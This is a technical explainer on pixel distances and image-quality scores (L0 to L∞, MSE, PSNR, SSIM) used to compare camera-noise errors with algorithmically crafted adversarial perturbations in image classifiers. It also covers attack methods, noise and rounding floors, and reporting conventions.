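# Distance and image-quality metrics for comparing natural and crafted adversarial perturbations in image classifiers

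## Natural and crafted errors in image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ballpoint" or "whistle". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs. They sometimes return different labels for two pictures that a person cannot tell apart, whether the difference between the pictures arose naturally or was crafted by an algorithm. Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno (2021), in *Really natural adversarial examples*, produced both kinds of error with one pen. They kept the pen and a webcam still and gave consecutive frames to a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The frames looked identical, yet the network labelled some of them "fountain pen" and others "revolver". Then they took frames that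 the network had classified correctly and ran algorithms that search for a small change that alters the label. The altered frames still looked like a pen, but the network labelled them "paddle", "projectile" or "speedboat".

In the recording, the frames differed only in camera noise. The altered frames are crafted adversarial examples because their changes were chosen deliberately, using an algorithm. Researchers call the "revolver" frames natural adversarial examples, but they also use that phrase for several other things. Whether natural or crafted examples lie farther from correctly classified images depends on the starting point of the measurement and on how the distance is interpreted.

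### Images as points

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. The network in the pen experiment takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 268,203 numbers. Each number is usually a whole number from 0 to 255, though researchers often rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Just as two numbers specify a point on a map, 268,203 numbers specify a point in a space of 268,203 dimensions. The classifier assigns a label to every point in that space, including the vast majority that don't resemble anything recognizable.

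The points that share a label form regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where the regions meet. A typical network computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest one, so on the boundary the top two scores tie. If F_c(x) is the score of label c for image x, and y is the correct label, the margin is

max over c ≠ y of F_c(x), minus F_y(x).

It is negative while the classifier is right, zero on the boundary and positive once some wrong label has overtaken the correct one.

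A reference image is the image from which one measures, usually one that the classifier gets right. The perturbation is what remains after subtracting the reference from the other image, value by value: where a pixel's red value goes from 120 to 123, the perturbation is 3. A pixel distance boils the whole perturbation down to one number. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of the field, give the standard definition of a crafted example in these terms. Take an image x that the classifier f labels correctly, and find the x′ that

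minimises ‖x′ − x‖, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x), with every value of x′ between 0 and 1.

The double bars stand for the chosen distance, and the last condition ensures that x′ is a displayable image. Finding the minimum is hard, so practical algorithms only approximate it, and some do not try to find it at all. The definition also requires two images, but many errors that people call natural involve only one.

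### What authors mean by "natural"

Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, trained 40 networks on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of faces. Each network classifies one attribute, such as whether the person is young or male. It outputs a single number, positive for "yes", so its decision boundary is the set of images that score zero. Attacks normally look for a small change that makes a correct answer wrong, but Rozsa and colleagues also looked for small changes that make wrong answers correct. They used the term "natural adversarial image" for a misclassified photograph that such a change corrects. In one case, a network had misclassified a man as a woman, and a perturbation too faint to see corrected the error. They had to magnify the perturbation fifty times to show it in print.

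These turned out to be common. In tests on 1,000 images from the training set, nearly 73% of the misclassified ones were of this kind, and wrong answers were easier to repair than right answers were to spoil. Longer training helped less than one would expect. With their own search method they counted 2,918 such cases, over all attributes, after two passes through the training data, and 1,639 of those were still there when training had finished. To decide what counts as imperceptible, they lined up the two images, compared their structure and set a similarity threshold of 0.95. (Their formula asks for a score *below* the threshold. That looks like a slip, since a higher score means a closer resemblance.)

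This pair of images is unusual because the misclassified image is the original photograph and an algorithm produced the correctly classified one. The distance between them roughly indicates how near the photograph lies to the decision boundary. It does not measure any real-world disturbance, because the perturbation is as artificial as in any attack.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) used its title phrase for the photographs in ImageNet-A, a test set of unmodified pictures kept because a standard network misclassified them. Pedraza and colleagues credit the term to this paper, though Rozsa and colleagues had used it three years earlier. A photograph in ImageNet-A has no correctly classified counterpart to serve as a reference image, so there is no perturbation or distance to measure.

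Pedraza and colleagues object that such pictures come from a deliberate search for borderline cases and look very different from the training images. They reserve "natural" for a frame that differs from a correctly classified one only by what the camera adds. This definition provides a reference image, which also comes from a camera. In their microscope work, it is the first frame of the video. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, relax the condition a little. They compare a frame with its neighbours in ordinary video, up to ten frames away, and human annotators discard the pairs that no longer look alike. The chosen frame serves as the reference, but the camera and object may have moved slightly, so the perturbation contains motion as well as noise.

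A fourth usage covers natural-looking pictures from a generative model, a network that produces images. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) starts from a given image and searches for a similar one that changes the label, so it has a reference image. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) builds pictures from scratch and has no reference. A recent example, *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026), instructs an image editor in plain language to change the background, the weather or the surface of an object, and keeps combining the instructions that raise the margin. The paper distinguishes this editing of a given image from methods that produce a new picture of the same concept from random noise. In all these cases an algorithm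 made the picture so that the classifier would fail, so the results belong with crafted examples even though they are called natural.

*Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) defines natural adversarial examples as the set of realistic images whose true label differs from the classifier's output, which is broad enough to cover all of these cases. Song, Kushman and colleagues had earlier defined almost the same set as unrestricted adversarial examples, and noted that it includes ordinary small-perturbation examples. Neither definition involves a distance, so the word "natural" in a title is a poor guide to what a paper could have measured. It is safer to check whether the paper compares each image with a second one, and where that second image came from.

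### How algorithms craft an error

An attacker wants a confident wrong answer and a small perturbation. These aims conflict because a more confident error generally requires a larger perturbation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attack algorithms, sorts attacks by which aim takes priority.

A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that causes any error, so it tends to stop just past the boundary. DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump, the algorithms that Pedraza and colleagues ran on the pen, are minimum-distance attacks. A fixed-budget attack causes the worst error it can within a set limit on the change. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) gives FGSM and PGD as examples. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the classifier's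 error, then shifts every value by the same amount in the direction that does. PGD repeats this step several times.

When FGSM is run with a fixed step, the experimenter more or less chooses the distance, and a tenth of it might have been enough to change the label. Comparing that distance with the size of camera noise therefore compares the noise with a setting. Readers can't tell from the algorithm's name alone whether a distance was chosen this way, because Rozsa and colleagues used FGSM to search for the minimum distance along a single direction. They doubled the step until the label changed, then repeatedly halved the interval to find the smallest step that worked.

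An unrestricted attack has no limit on pixel distance and may, for example, recolour an image or edit it with a generative model. Other criteria must therefore determine which altered images count as adversarial. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) set out such criteria in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing these images on people. The classifier must label the original correctly and the altered image incorrectly, while people must give both the same label. When people rate how modified the images look, the average for altered images must also stay within a set tolerance of the average for originals. Because the definition requires an original, it excludes images generated from scratch.

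### Which scores apply

Besides pixel distances, there are image-quality scores, which differ in the input they need. A full-reference score, such as SSIM or MAD, compares an image with its reference and is designed to weight the differences roughly as a viewer would. A no-reference score, such as NIQE or BRISQUE, rates how distorted an image looks on its own. A distributional score, such as FID, compares two sets of images, so it can't be computed for a single image.

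| What "natural" refers to | Image to measure from | Usable measures |
|---|---|---|
| A misclassified photograph that a tiny change corrects | The corrected copy, made by an algorithm | Pixel distances and full-reference scores, as measures of the correction |
| A photograph collected because models fail on it | None | No-reference scores; distributional scores for the collection |
| A frame that differs from a correct one by camera noise | A correctly classified frame of the same scene | Pixel distances, full-reference and no-reference scores |
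| A generated edit of a given image | The given image | Full-reference and no-reference scores; pixel distances mostly register how much of the scene changed |
| An image generated from scratch | None | No-reference scores; distributional scores for a set |

### Three questions behind one number

Researchers usually report a distance to estimate whether a person would notice a change to an image, how close the image is to being misclassified, or how likely such a change is to occur. A distance that is useful for one of these purposes may be useless for the others.

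Rozsa and colleagues rejected the common pixel distances as measures of whether a person would notice a perturbation, because these distances change greatly under tiny geometric shifts that leave an image plausible. For example, if a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every value flips from one end of the scale to the other. The pixel distance is then as large as it can be, but a viewer sees the same stripes. Whether a person notices a change also depends on how they view the image. Someone who compares two frames side by side may spot a difference that nobody would suspect from the altered frame alone, and the SCOOTER definition concerns the image alone. Serban and colleagues argue that invisibility matters less for security than researchers usually assume, since in most deployments no human checks the input and the classifier itself does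 not distinguish small perturbations from large ones.

An image's closeness to an error is its distance to the nearest point with a different label. If an attack succeeds at distance d, the boundary is at most d away, but it may be closer. Cinà and colleagues therefore take, for each image, the smallest distance that any attack in their benchmark found, and treat even that as an estimate.

A lower bound on the distance to the nearest error requires a limit on how fast the scores can change. If the correct label leads every rival by at least 0.6, and no lead can shrink by more than 0.2 per unit of distance, then any error is at least 3 units away. For real networks, the provable limits on the rate of change tend to be so loose that the guaranteed distance is close to zero.

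Serban and colleagues describe two ways to summarize errors over a whole set of images. One is the share of images with an error within a fixed distance, and the other is the average distance to the nearest error among those images. The two can rank classifiers differently. For example, one classifier might have errors within 1 unit for 2 images in 100, at an average distance of 0.1, while another has them for 90 in 100, at an average distance of 0.9. The first is worse by average distance but far better by share. Serban and colleagues give the share more weight because a classifier with a low share is robust most of the time.

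Neither summary includes the probability that the change will occur. An image can be perturbed in an enormous number of directions at any given distance, and an attack picks one that fools the classifier. Zhao and colleagues note that such worst-case perturbations fool classifiers far more often than even larger random noise, and that a classifier in use is unlikely to encounter them. Shankar and colleagues say the same of carefully crafted perturbations in general. So a camera may never record a crafted image, even if the perturbation is invisible and very small, while daily changes in the weather alter almost every pixel.

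Estimating how often natural changes cause errors requires a sample of the changes that actually occur, chosen without favouring those that cause errors. The pen recording doesn't meet this requirement, because Pedraza and colleagues watched the live output and moved the pen until the label began to flicker. "Revolver" was then the network's top answer in 60% of the frames. This shows that camera noise can change the output of a classifier that is already close to switching labels, but it doesn't show how often a pen on a desk will be classified as a gun.

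## Collecting image pairs that can be compared

To compare natural and crafted errors, an experimenter needs a reference image, a second image of the same scene that the classifier happens to get wrong, and a copy of the reference that an algorithm has altered until the classifier gets it wrong. The experimenter should measure the distance to each misclassified image from the same reference, because images differ greatly in how close they lie to the decision boundary. If the natural errors come from scenes near the boundary and the attacks start from scenes far from it, the difference in average distance partly reflects the choice of scenes.

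### Natural pairs

With a fixed camera and a still object, frames differ little except in sensor noise, lighting flicker and video compression. This is the cleanest way to isolate the camera's effects. However, a classifier gives most objects the same label in every frame, so the experimenter has to search for objects near the decision boundary, as Pedraza and colleagues did with the pen.

Neighbouring video frames are easier to collect in bulk. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses 380,000 short YouTube clips of everyday objects. Gu and colleagues picked 56,209 reference frames, each from a different shot, and took the five frames before and after each one at 15 frames per second. A neighbour counts as a natural error if the network classifies the reference frame correctly but the neighbour incorrectly. The object and camera may move and the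 light may change between the two frames, and a longer gap allows more change. Networks trained on ImageNet alone lost an average of 27% in accuracy on these frames, so Gu and colleagues also trained their networks on video frames. Otherwise many errors would have come from unfamiliar pictures rather than from the small change between neighbours.

The third option is to simulate the disturbance by adding blur, noise or fog to a clean photograph. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known collection of this kind, ImageNet-C. The images in each pair differ only in the chosen corruption, and the supply of pairs is unlimited. But the experimenter now has to choose the size of the perturbation, which benchmarks usually express as a severity level from 1 to 5. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image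 Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these levels change ordinary photographs. Some of its averages follow, in PSNR, which expresses the mean squared pixel error in decibels. Higher values mean more similar images, and a drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error.

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 15.8 | 10.6 |
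| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Spatter | 38.7 | 22.5 | 16.9 |
| Elastic distortion | 14.4 | 18.7 | 18.2 |

At level 3, fog produces nearly 30 times the squared error of JPEG compression, and elastic distortion is milder at level 3 than at level 1. A corruption's name is not enough to identify it, since Becker and colleagues show two programs that use different scales for "Gaussian blur".

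Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, apply each of nine corruptions at five evenly spaced settings across a range they consider realistic. This approach avoids relying on a single arbitrary level, but they still had to choose the limits of the range.

### The noise floor

The frames of a still object that the classifier gets right may lie as far from the reference as the frames it gets wrong. If the failing frames lie at a Euclidean (L2) distance of about 730, natural errors do not necessarily begin at that distance.

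A simple model shows why this is likely. In it, each pixel value has independent random noise with a standard deviation of σ levels on the 0-to-255 scale, so the difference between two frames at each value has a standard deviation of σ√2. Over n values, the L2 distance between the frames is close to σ√(2n), which is 732 for the 268,203 values of the pen images when σ = 1. Chance typically changes this distance by only about 1, because the many small differences average out. Practically every frame is therefore about 732 from the reference, whatever label the classifier gives it, and the failing frames differ from the others in the direction of their noise rather than its size.

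Noise in real cameras is less regular than this, so the experimenter should measure the floor rather than calculate it. This means recording the distance from each reference to the correctly classified frames as well as the misclassified ones, under the same conditions and with the same time gap. If the two sets of distances match, the size of the change doesn't explain the errors. If the misclassified frames are farther from the reference, it may be part of the explanation.

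Gu and colleagues include this control by plotting the distances for 10,000 pairs of adjacent frames beside those for the pairs in which the network went wrong. Before any selection for errors, the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single pixel value, averaged 213 out of a possible 255. With simulated corruptions, the corrupted copies that the classifier still classifies correctly serve as the control. Crafted images also have a small baseline distance, which comes from rounding to whole pixel values.

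### How an attack arrives at a distance

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, proposed as a way to measure robustness, treats the decision boundary as if it were flat. F_y and F_c are again the scores of the correct label and a rival. The gradient of a score gives the direction in which it rises fastest, and w, the gradient of F_c minus the gradient of F_y, gives the direction in which the rival catches up fastest. The estimated distance to the boundary with that rival is

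(F_y(x) − F_c(x)) / ‖w‖.

Suppose one rival class scores 0.6 below the current class and closes the gap by 0.2 per unit of distance, while another scores 0.9 below and closes it by 0.45. The estimated distances are 3 units and 2 units, so DeepFool moves 2 units towards the second rival, even though its score is lower. The step may fall short because real boundaries curve, so the algorithm recalculates everything at the new point and steps again. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as stopping at the first image with a different label. That image is the nearest error if the classifier is linear, but *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that this isn't guaranteed for a neural network.

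The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), combines distance and error in one quantity. It picks a wrong label t and searches for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(max over i ≠ t of F_i(x′) − F_t(x′), −κ).

The first term grows with distance. With κ = 0, the second is positive until label t has the highest score and zero from then on, so going farther gains nothing. A larger κ requires a more confident error, which generally takes a greater distance. The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the image stays near the reference and keeps its label, and if it is too large, the image ends up farther away than necessary. The attack therefore runs repeatedly with different values of c and keeps the closest successful image. This search takes a lot of computation because the best value varies by orders of magnitude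 between images and models, as Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) note in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, designed HopSkipJump for an attacker who sees only the label that the classifier returns, without scores or gradients. As *Back in Black* (2021) describes it, the attack adds random noise to the image until the label changes, then uses binary search between the clean and noisy images to locate the decision boundary. From there it tries small changes in many directions and uses the resulting labels to estimate which direction leads most directly into the wrong label's region. It takes a step in that direction, searches back towards the clean image for the boundary, and repeats. The first misclassified image may be very noisy, and the distance from the clean image shrinks over the rounds, so a HopSkipJump distance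 depends on how many queries the experimenter allowed.

PGD repeats small FGSM steps within a limit ε, often on the L∞ distance. After each step, it moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. The procedure does not favour smaller changes, so after enough steps many values are at or near the limit. If ε is 8 levels and all 268,203 values of an image reach the limit, the L∞ distance is 8 and the L2 distance is 8 × √268,203, or about 4,143. With ε = 4, both would be half as large. The distance therefore depends mostly on the experimenter's setting, as it does with a fixed FGSM step.

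PGD can still yield a meaningful distance, as FGSM did for Rozsa and colleagues. Rony and colleagues observe that finding the smallest perturbation is equivalent to solving the fixed-limit problem for every possible limit. An experimenter can therefore run PGD with increasing limits and record the lowest limit that produces an error for each image.

### Settings that change the result

The distance that a minimum-distance attack finds also depends on the attack's settings. Rony and colleagues ran their own algorithm on one image of a handwritten digit, using the same network with and without a smoothing step. The L2 distance was 1.71 with smoothing and 2.13 without, about 25% more. Stopping the search too early also increases the distance. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) deals with this by choosing Carlini-Wagner settings at which further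 iterations no longer lower the distance, and it reports those settings (500 iterations and ten search steps for c).

The distance also depends on whether the attack must produce a particular wrong label. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so its true minimum distance can't exceed that of a targeted one. DeepFool is untargeted only, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), while the Carlini-Wagner formula requires a target. To compare them fairly, one can run Carlini-Wagner for each wrong label and keep the smallest distance. Camera noise has no target either, so the untargeted distance is the better match for an accidental error. A targeted attack is useful for a narrower comparison, such as how far the pen image is from the nearest image classified as "revolver", the label that noise alone produced.

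The analysis should keep only successful attacks, since an image that is still classified correctly doesn't show how large a change caused an error. But this filter can make weak attacks look better than they are. If one attack succeeds on the 60 easiest of 100 images at an average distance of 1, and another succeeds on all 100 at an average of 1.5, the first seems to need smaller changes, even though the second may have found a closer error for each of those 60. The analysis should therefore report success rates and compare distances on the images where both attacks succeeded.

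The starting images also need to be filtered to remove any that the network already misclassifies. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of resistance to random noise and to attacks, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the published code for an earlier method apparently counted such images. They calculated their own noise scores only from images that the network initially classified correctly.

### What to hold equal

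Natural and crafted perturbations can be any size, so a comparison must hold some property equal, and it can't then measure differences in that property. For example, matching image pairs by distance shows which kind of perturbation does more damage, but not which kind moves images farther from the originals.

Zhang and colleagues limit both random noise and attacks to a region around each image. A standard network for small photographs kept 97.64% of its correct answers under uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, and 47.07% at 0.12. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its accuracy was zero. The same limit doesn't imply the same distance on every measure. Noise spread evenly between −ε and ε has about 58% of the L2 size of an attack that pushes every value to the limit. Matching by distance also works poorly for shifts and rotations, because their pixel distance can be very large, as with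 the striped pattern. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts such changes as safe because they preserve the true label, but an attack allowed the same distance could replace much of the picture.

The alternative is to match perturbations by how much they reduce accuracy. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, did this for one attack (a close relative of PGD) and six simulated natural perturbations: elastic deformation, a wave-shaped distortion, an occluding dot, Gaussian noise, altered colour saturation and blur. On each of five image collections, they tuned every perturbation until it lowered a standard network's accuracy by 10 percentage points. The drops within a collection had a standard deviation of at most 0.26.

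They then trained networks on each kind of perturbed image and tested them on the others. Training on attacked images lowered accuracy on clean images in four of the five collections and made natural perturbations more harmful, sometimes doubling the loss. Training on natural perturbations helped against the attack, removing the whole 10-point loss for birds and cars and cutting it to 2 or 3 points in two other collections. Elastic deformation, waves and occlusion gave the broadest protection. Halving the number of attack steps and retuning the attack's limit to restore the 10-point drop changed the results little, except on the birds.

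Gulshad and colleagues don't report how far the matched images lie from their originals, although their matching allows these distances to vary. The same drop in accuracy can also arise in very different ways. A dot may hide the whole object in a tenth of the images and do no harm in the rest, while an attack shifts every image slightly. An attack that lowers accuracy by only 10 points is also mild, which probably explains much of the protection that training on natural perturbations gives. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a network trained on uniform noise had an accuracy of 0.05% under PGD. They also found that training on attacks improves resistance to noise, whereas Gulshad and colleagues found that it reduces resistance to natural perturbations. Part of this disagreement may come from how accuracy is scored. Training on PGD images lowered clean accuracy from 94.85% to 83.83%,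 and a score that includes only images the network classifies correctly before they are perturbed leaves out that loss.

Matching by accuracy drop also fails for ordinary video. Neighbouring frames are equally hard on average, so about as many predictions change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and there is no drop to match. Gu and colleagues therefore measure the share of correctly classified frames whose neighbour is also classified correctly. Camera and video pairs can instead be matched on a single error per reference. For each misclassified frame, one can attack its reference until the label changes, then compare the reference's distance to the misclassified frame with its distance to the attacked image.

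A third rule is to match by visibility. In *RobustSpring*, a benchmark for programs that estimate motion and depth, Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) tuned 20 corruptions using SSIM, which equals 1 for identical images. They generally aimed for about 0.7, but used 0.2 for noise because noise lowers SSIM more than blur of similar visibility does. They checked their choices in a study with human viewers. These thresholds don't transfer automatically to other work. The heaviest Gaussian noise that Becker and colleagues measured has an SSIM of about 0.93 despite its very low PSNR, which suggests the two groups computed SSIM differently.

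Becker and colleagues leave each corruption at its original levels instead of forcing a match, and report three similarity scores beside them so that readers can find comparable cases themselves. This is more informative than the approach in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), which defines five levels for corruptions and another five for attacks through parameters such as step size and iteration count. Sharing level 3 therefore doesn't make a blur and a PGD attack comparable.

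### What to report

A reader can interpret a published distance only if the report states:

- which image served as the reference, and whether the classifier got it right;
- the resolution at which the experimenter measured the distance, since L2 tends to grow with the number of pixels;
- the value range, since L2 and L∞ distances are 255 times larger on the 0-to-255 scale than on the 0-to-1 scale;
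- the attack and its settings, including the distance it minimises or limits, the limit itself, the number of iterations or queries, the required confidence and any target label;
- how many images the attack started from, how many it solved, and which of them the average includes;
- the spread as well as the mean, separately for failing frames, correctly classified frames and crafted images.

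## Computing pixel distances

A perturbation v is a list of n differences, v_1 to v_n, and each pixel distance combines them into one number in a different way.

### The Lp family

For any p above zero, the Lp distance is

‖v‖_p = (|v_1|^p + |v_2|^p + … + |v_n|^p)^(1/p).

Researchers mostly use four versions:

- L1 = |v_1| + … + |v_n|, the total change.
- L2 = √(v_1² + … + v_n²), the Euclidean distance.
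- L∞ = the largest |v_i|, which the formula approaches as p grows.
- L0 = the number of differences that are not zero. The formula breaks down at p = 0, so L0 has this separate definition.

If the perturbation is (3, −4, 0), then L0 is 2, L1 is 7, L2 is 5 and L∞ is 4. At p = 10, the formula gives 4.02, which is already close to L∞. Doubling the perturbation doubles L1, L2 and L∞ but leaves L0 at 2, because L0 ignores the size of each change.

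L∞ measures only the largest change. Neighbouring video frames can therefore have an average L∞ distance of 213 out of 255, because one pixel on a moving edge is enough to produce a large value. L1 sums the changes regardless of how concentrated they are, so one change of 100 levels gives the same distance as a hundred changes of 1 level. L2 gives 100 for the single change and 10 for the hundred small ones, but many different perturbations still have the same L2 distance.

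In *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023) trained a program to use a single distance to predict whether a detector would flag an attacked image. Predictions from L0 were right 70% or 73% of the time, depending on the detector. L∞ gave 76% and 79%, and L1 and L2 gave between 82% and 84%.

Wang and Bovik (2009) point out in *Mean Squared Error* that Lp distances, including all four described here, ignore the order of the values, the sign of each change, its location and its relation to the original picture. For example, shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way destroys the picture but leaves every Lp distance unchanged.

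### Mean squared error and PSNR

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences:

MSE = (v_1² + … + v_n²) / n = L2² / n.

Puccetti and colleagues print this formula without the square, presumably by mistake. Increases and decreases would then cancel, so an image with half its values raised by 8 levels and half lowered by 8 would have an error of zero. For colour images, *Image Thresholding* (2026) describes the usual practice of computing the MSE for each channel and averaging the results. This equals the average over all n values because the channels are the same size.

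PSNR puts the MSE on a decibel scale:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(R² / MSE),

where R is the full range of a pixel value, either 255 or 1. Substituting L2²/n for the MSE gives

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(R√n) − 20 log₁₀(L2).

For a fixed image size and value range, the first term is constant, so PSNR falls whenever L2 rises, and both measures rank image pairs by distortion in the same order. Doubling L2 lowers PSNR by about 6 decibels. Wang and Bovik say that PSNR is useful for comparing images with different value ranges but otherwise adds nothing to the MSE.

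At a fixed image size, PSNR is a logarithmic function of L2, so both metrics rank images in the same order. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) reports human ratings of 360 attacked images, all 299 by 299 pixels. L2 and PSNR had the same rank correlation with the ratings, 0.958. Their linear correlations differed (0.914 for L2 and 0.962 for PSNR) because the logarithm changes the spacing between scores. So if a paper finds that an attack beats a camera frame on both L2 and PSNR at one image size, the two results are the same finding.

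PSNR also converts to a typical error per value, R × 10^(−PSNR/20). For example, the mildest Gaussian noise that Becker and colleagues measured had an average PSNR of 22.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 20 grey levels per value.

### Three perturbations of one image

Suppose again that an attack changes all 268,203 values of a 299 × 299 image by 8 levels, a common limit. On the 0-to-1 scale, each change is 8/255, or about 0.031, so the L2 distance is √268,203 × 8/255, or about 16.2. The PSNR is 20 log₁₀(255/8), or about 30.1 decibels. The table compares this change with two concentrated ones.

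| Measure, on the 0-to-1 scale | Every value moves by 8 levels | One value goes from 0 to 255 | A black square of 20 × 20 pixels turns white |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, counting values | 268,203 | 1 | 1,200 |
| L1 | 8,414 | 1 | 1,200 |
| L2 | 16.2 | 1 | 34.6 |
| L∞ | 0.031 | 1 | 1 |
| PSNR (decibels) | 30.1 | 54.3 | 23.5 |

The change that affects every value is the smallest of the three under L∞, the largest under L1 and L0, and in between under L2. PSNR necessarily gives the same order as L2.

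L2 always lies between L∞ and √n times L∞. It equals L∞ when only one value changes, and it reaches the upper limit when every value changes by the same amount. At this image size, L2 can be from 1 to 518 times L∞. An attack with a limit on L∞ can spread small changes over the whole image, while a camera frame may contain a few large changes at an edge. Comparing the two by L∞ alone favours the attack, so a comparison should also report L2.

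### The rounding floor

Image files store pixel values as whole numbers. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* that a classifier rescales these numbers to a continuous range before passing them to the network. Most attacks alter the rescaled values, which can be fractions, so the experimenter has to round the result to save it as an image.

If the fractional parts are spread evenly, each rounding error is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 levels. The mean squared error is then 1/12, and its square root is about 0.29 levels. Over 268,203 values, the L2 distance is 0.29 × √268,203, or about 150 levels, which is 0.59 on the 0-to-1 scale. The PSNR is about 59 decibels.

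Wang and Bovik note that the squared errors of independent distortions add. Rounding therefore barely affects the attack with an L2 distance of 16.2, since √(16.2² + 0.59²) is still about 16.2. At a distance of 1, rounding raises the total to about 1.16. At smaller distances the two errors are no longer independent, because rounding starts to undo the attack.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports an average L2 distance of 0.32 for untargeted attacks at this image size. If that perturbation were spread evenly, each value would change by 0.16 levels, and rounding would restore the original image exactly. Any change that survives rounding is at least one level, so a rounded image at a distance of 0.32 can differ from the original in at most about 6,700 values, or 2.5% of the total. Carlini and Wagner therefore round each attacked image and, if that spoils the attack,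 search for a nearby whole-number image by changing one pixel value at a time.

A typical rounding error is 0.59, but the distance between two different saved images can be as small as 0.004, which is a change of one level in one value. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) uses a rounding method that keeps the distance low while preserving the wrong label. One of its attacks has an average L2 distance of 84 levels on images of 224 by 224 pixels, where ordinary rounding error would be about 112 levels.

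Many attacks do not correct for rounding. Bu and colleagues analysed 35 attack methods and found that rounding could affect 29 of them. In tests of 20 attack programs, 14 became less successful after rounding, and the success rate could fall from 100% to 10%. FGSM was the only attack for which they could avoid the problem by changing the settings. An experimenter should therefore save the attacked image, reload it, and check that the classifier still gets it wrong before measuring the distance.

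The rounding method also affects the distance. *DMS* (2024) lists rounding to the nearest whole number, cutting off the decimals and rounding up. Cutting off the decimals produces errors between 0 and 1 level, which doubles the floor to an L2 distance of about 1.17. It can distort a very faint attack even more. If an attack lowers half the values by a hundredth of a level and raises the rest by as much, rounding to the nearest whole number restores the original, but cutting off the decimals lowers half the values by a full level, for an L2 distance of about 1.4. Programmers can make this mistake without noticing because some software cuts off decimals by default when converting values to whole numbers.

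### The two-frame floor

In the simple noise model of the previous section, two frames of a still scene differ by √2 times the noise of one frame, because the variances of independent noise patterns add. With σ = 1 level, the L2 distance between the frames is 732 levels, or 2.87 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the PSNR is 45.1 decibels. The distance from one frame to a noise-free picture of the scene would be 2.03, with a PSNR of 48.1 decibels. An attacked copy contains the same noise as its reference, so the noise cancels in the subtraction and only the rounding floor applies.

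The factor of √2 applies only if the noise in the two frames is independent. If the noise patterns have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference becomes σ√(2(1 − ρ)). Video compression can copy a still background from one frame to the next, which pushes ρ towards 1 and the distance towards zero. Lighting flicker increases the distance, which rises from 732 to about 897 levels if the whole second frame is one level brighter.

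Using the average of several frames as the reference lowers the floor. With K frames, the factor falls from √2 to √(1 + 1/K), which is about 1.03 for 16 frames. However, the average is a new image, so the experimenter has to check that the model classifies it correctly and also start the attack from it.

### Checking published distances

Several common errors and differences in convention can make published distances incomparable. Most leave traces in a results table.

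| Cause | Effect on the numbers | Sign in a table |
|---|---|---|
| Values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 | L1, L2 and L∞ are 255 times larger | L∞ is above 1 |
| The R in the PSNR formula doesn't match the value range | PSNR is off by 48.1 decibels | PSNR is negative, or far too high for the stated L2 |
| "L2" is really L2/√n | The distance is 518 times smaller at 299 × 299 × 3 | L2 is smaller than L∞ for the same images |
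| Image sizes differ | L2 grows with √n for the same change per value | L2 differs although PSNR agrees |
| Someone resized the images before measuring | L2 changes, and PSNR may too | L2 and PSNR imply the wrong number of values |
| L0 counts colour channels instead of pixels | L0 is up to three times larger | L0 exceeds height × width |
| The average is over PSNR values instead of squared errors | PSNR is higher | PSNR is higher than the average L2 implies |

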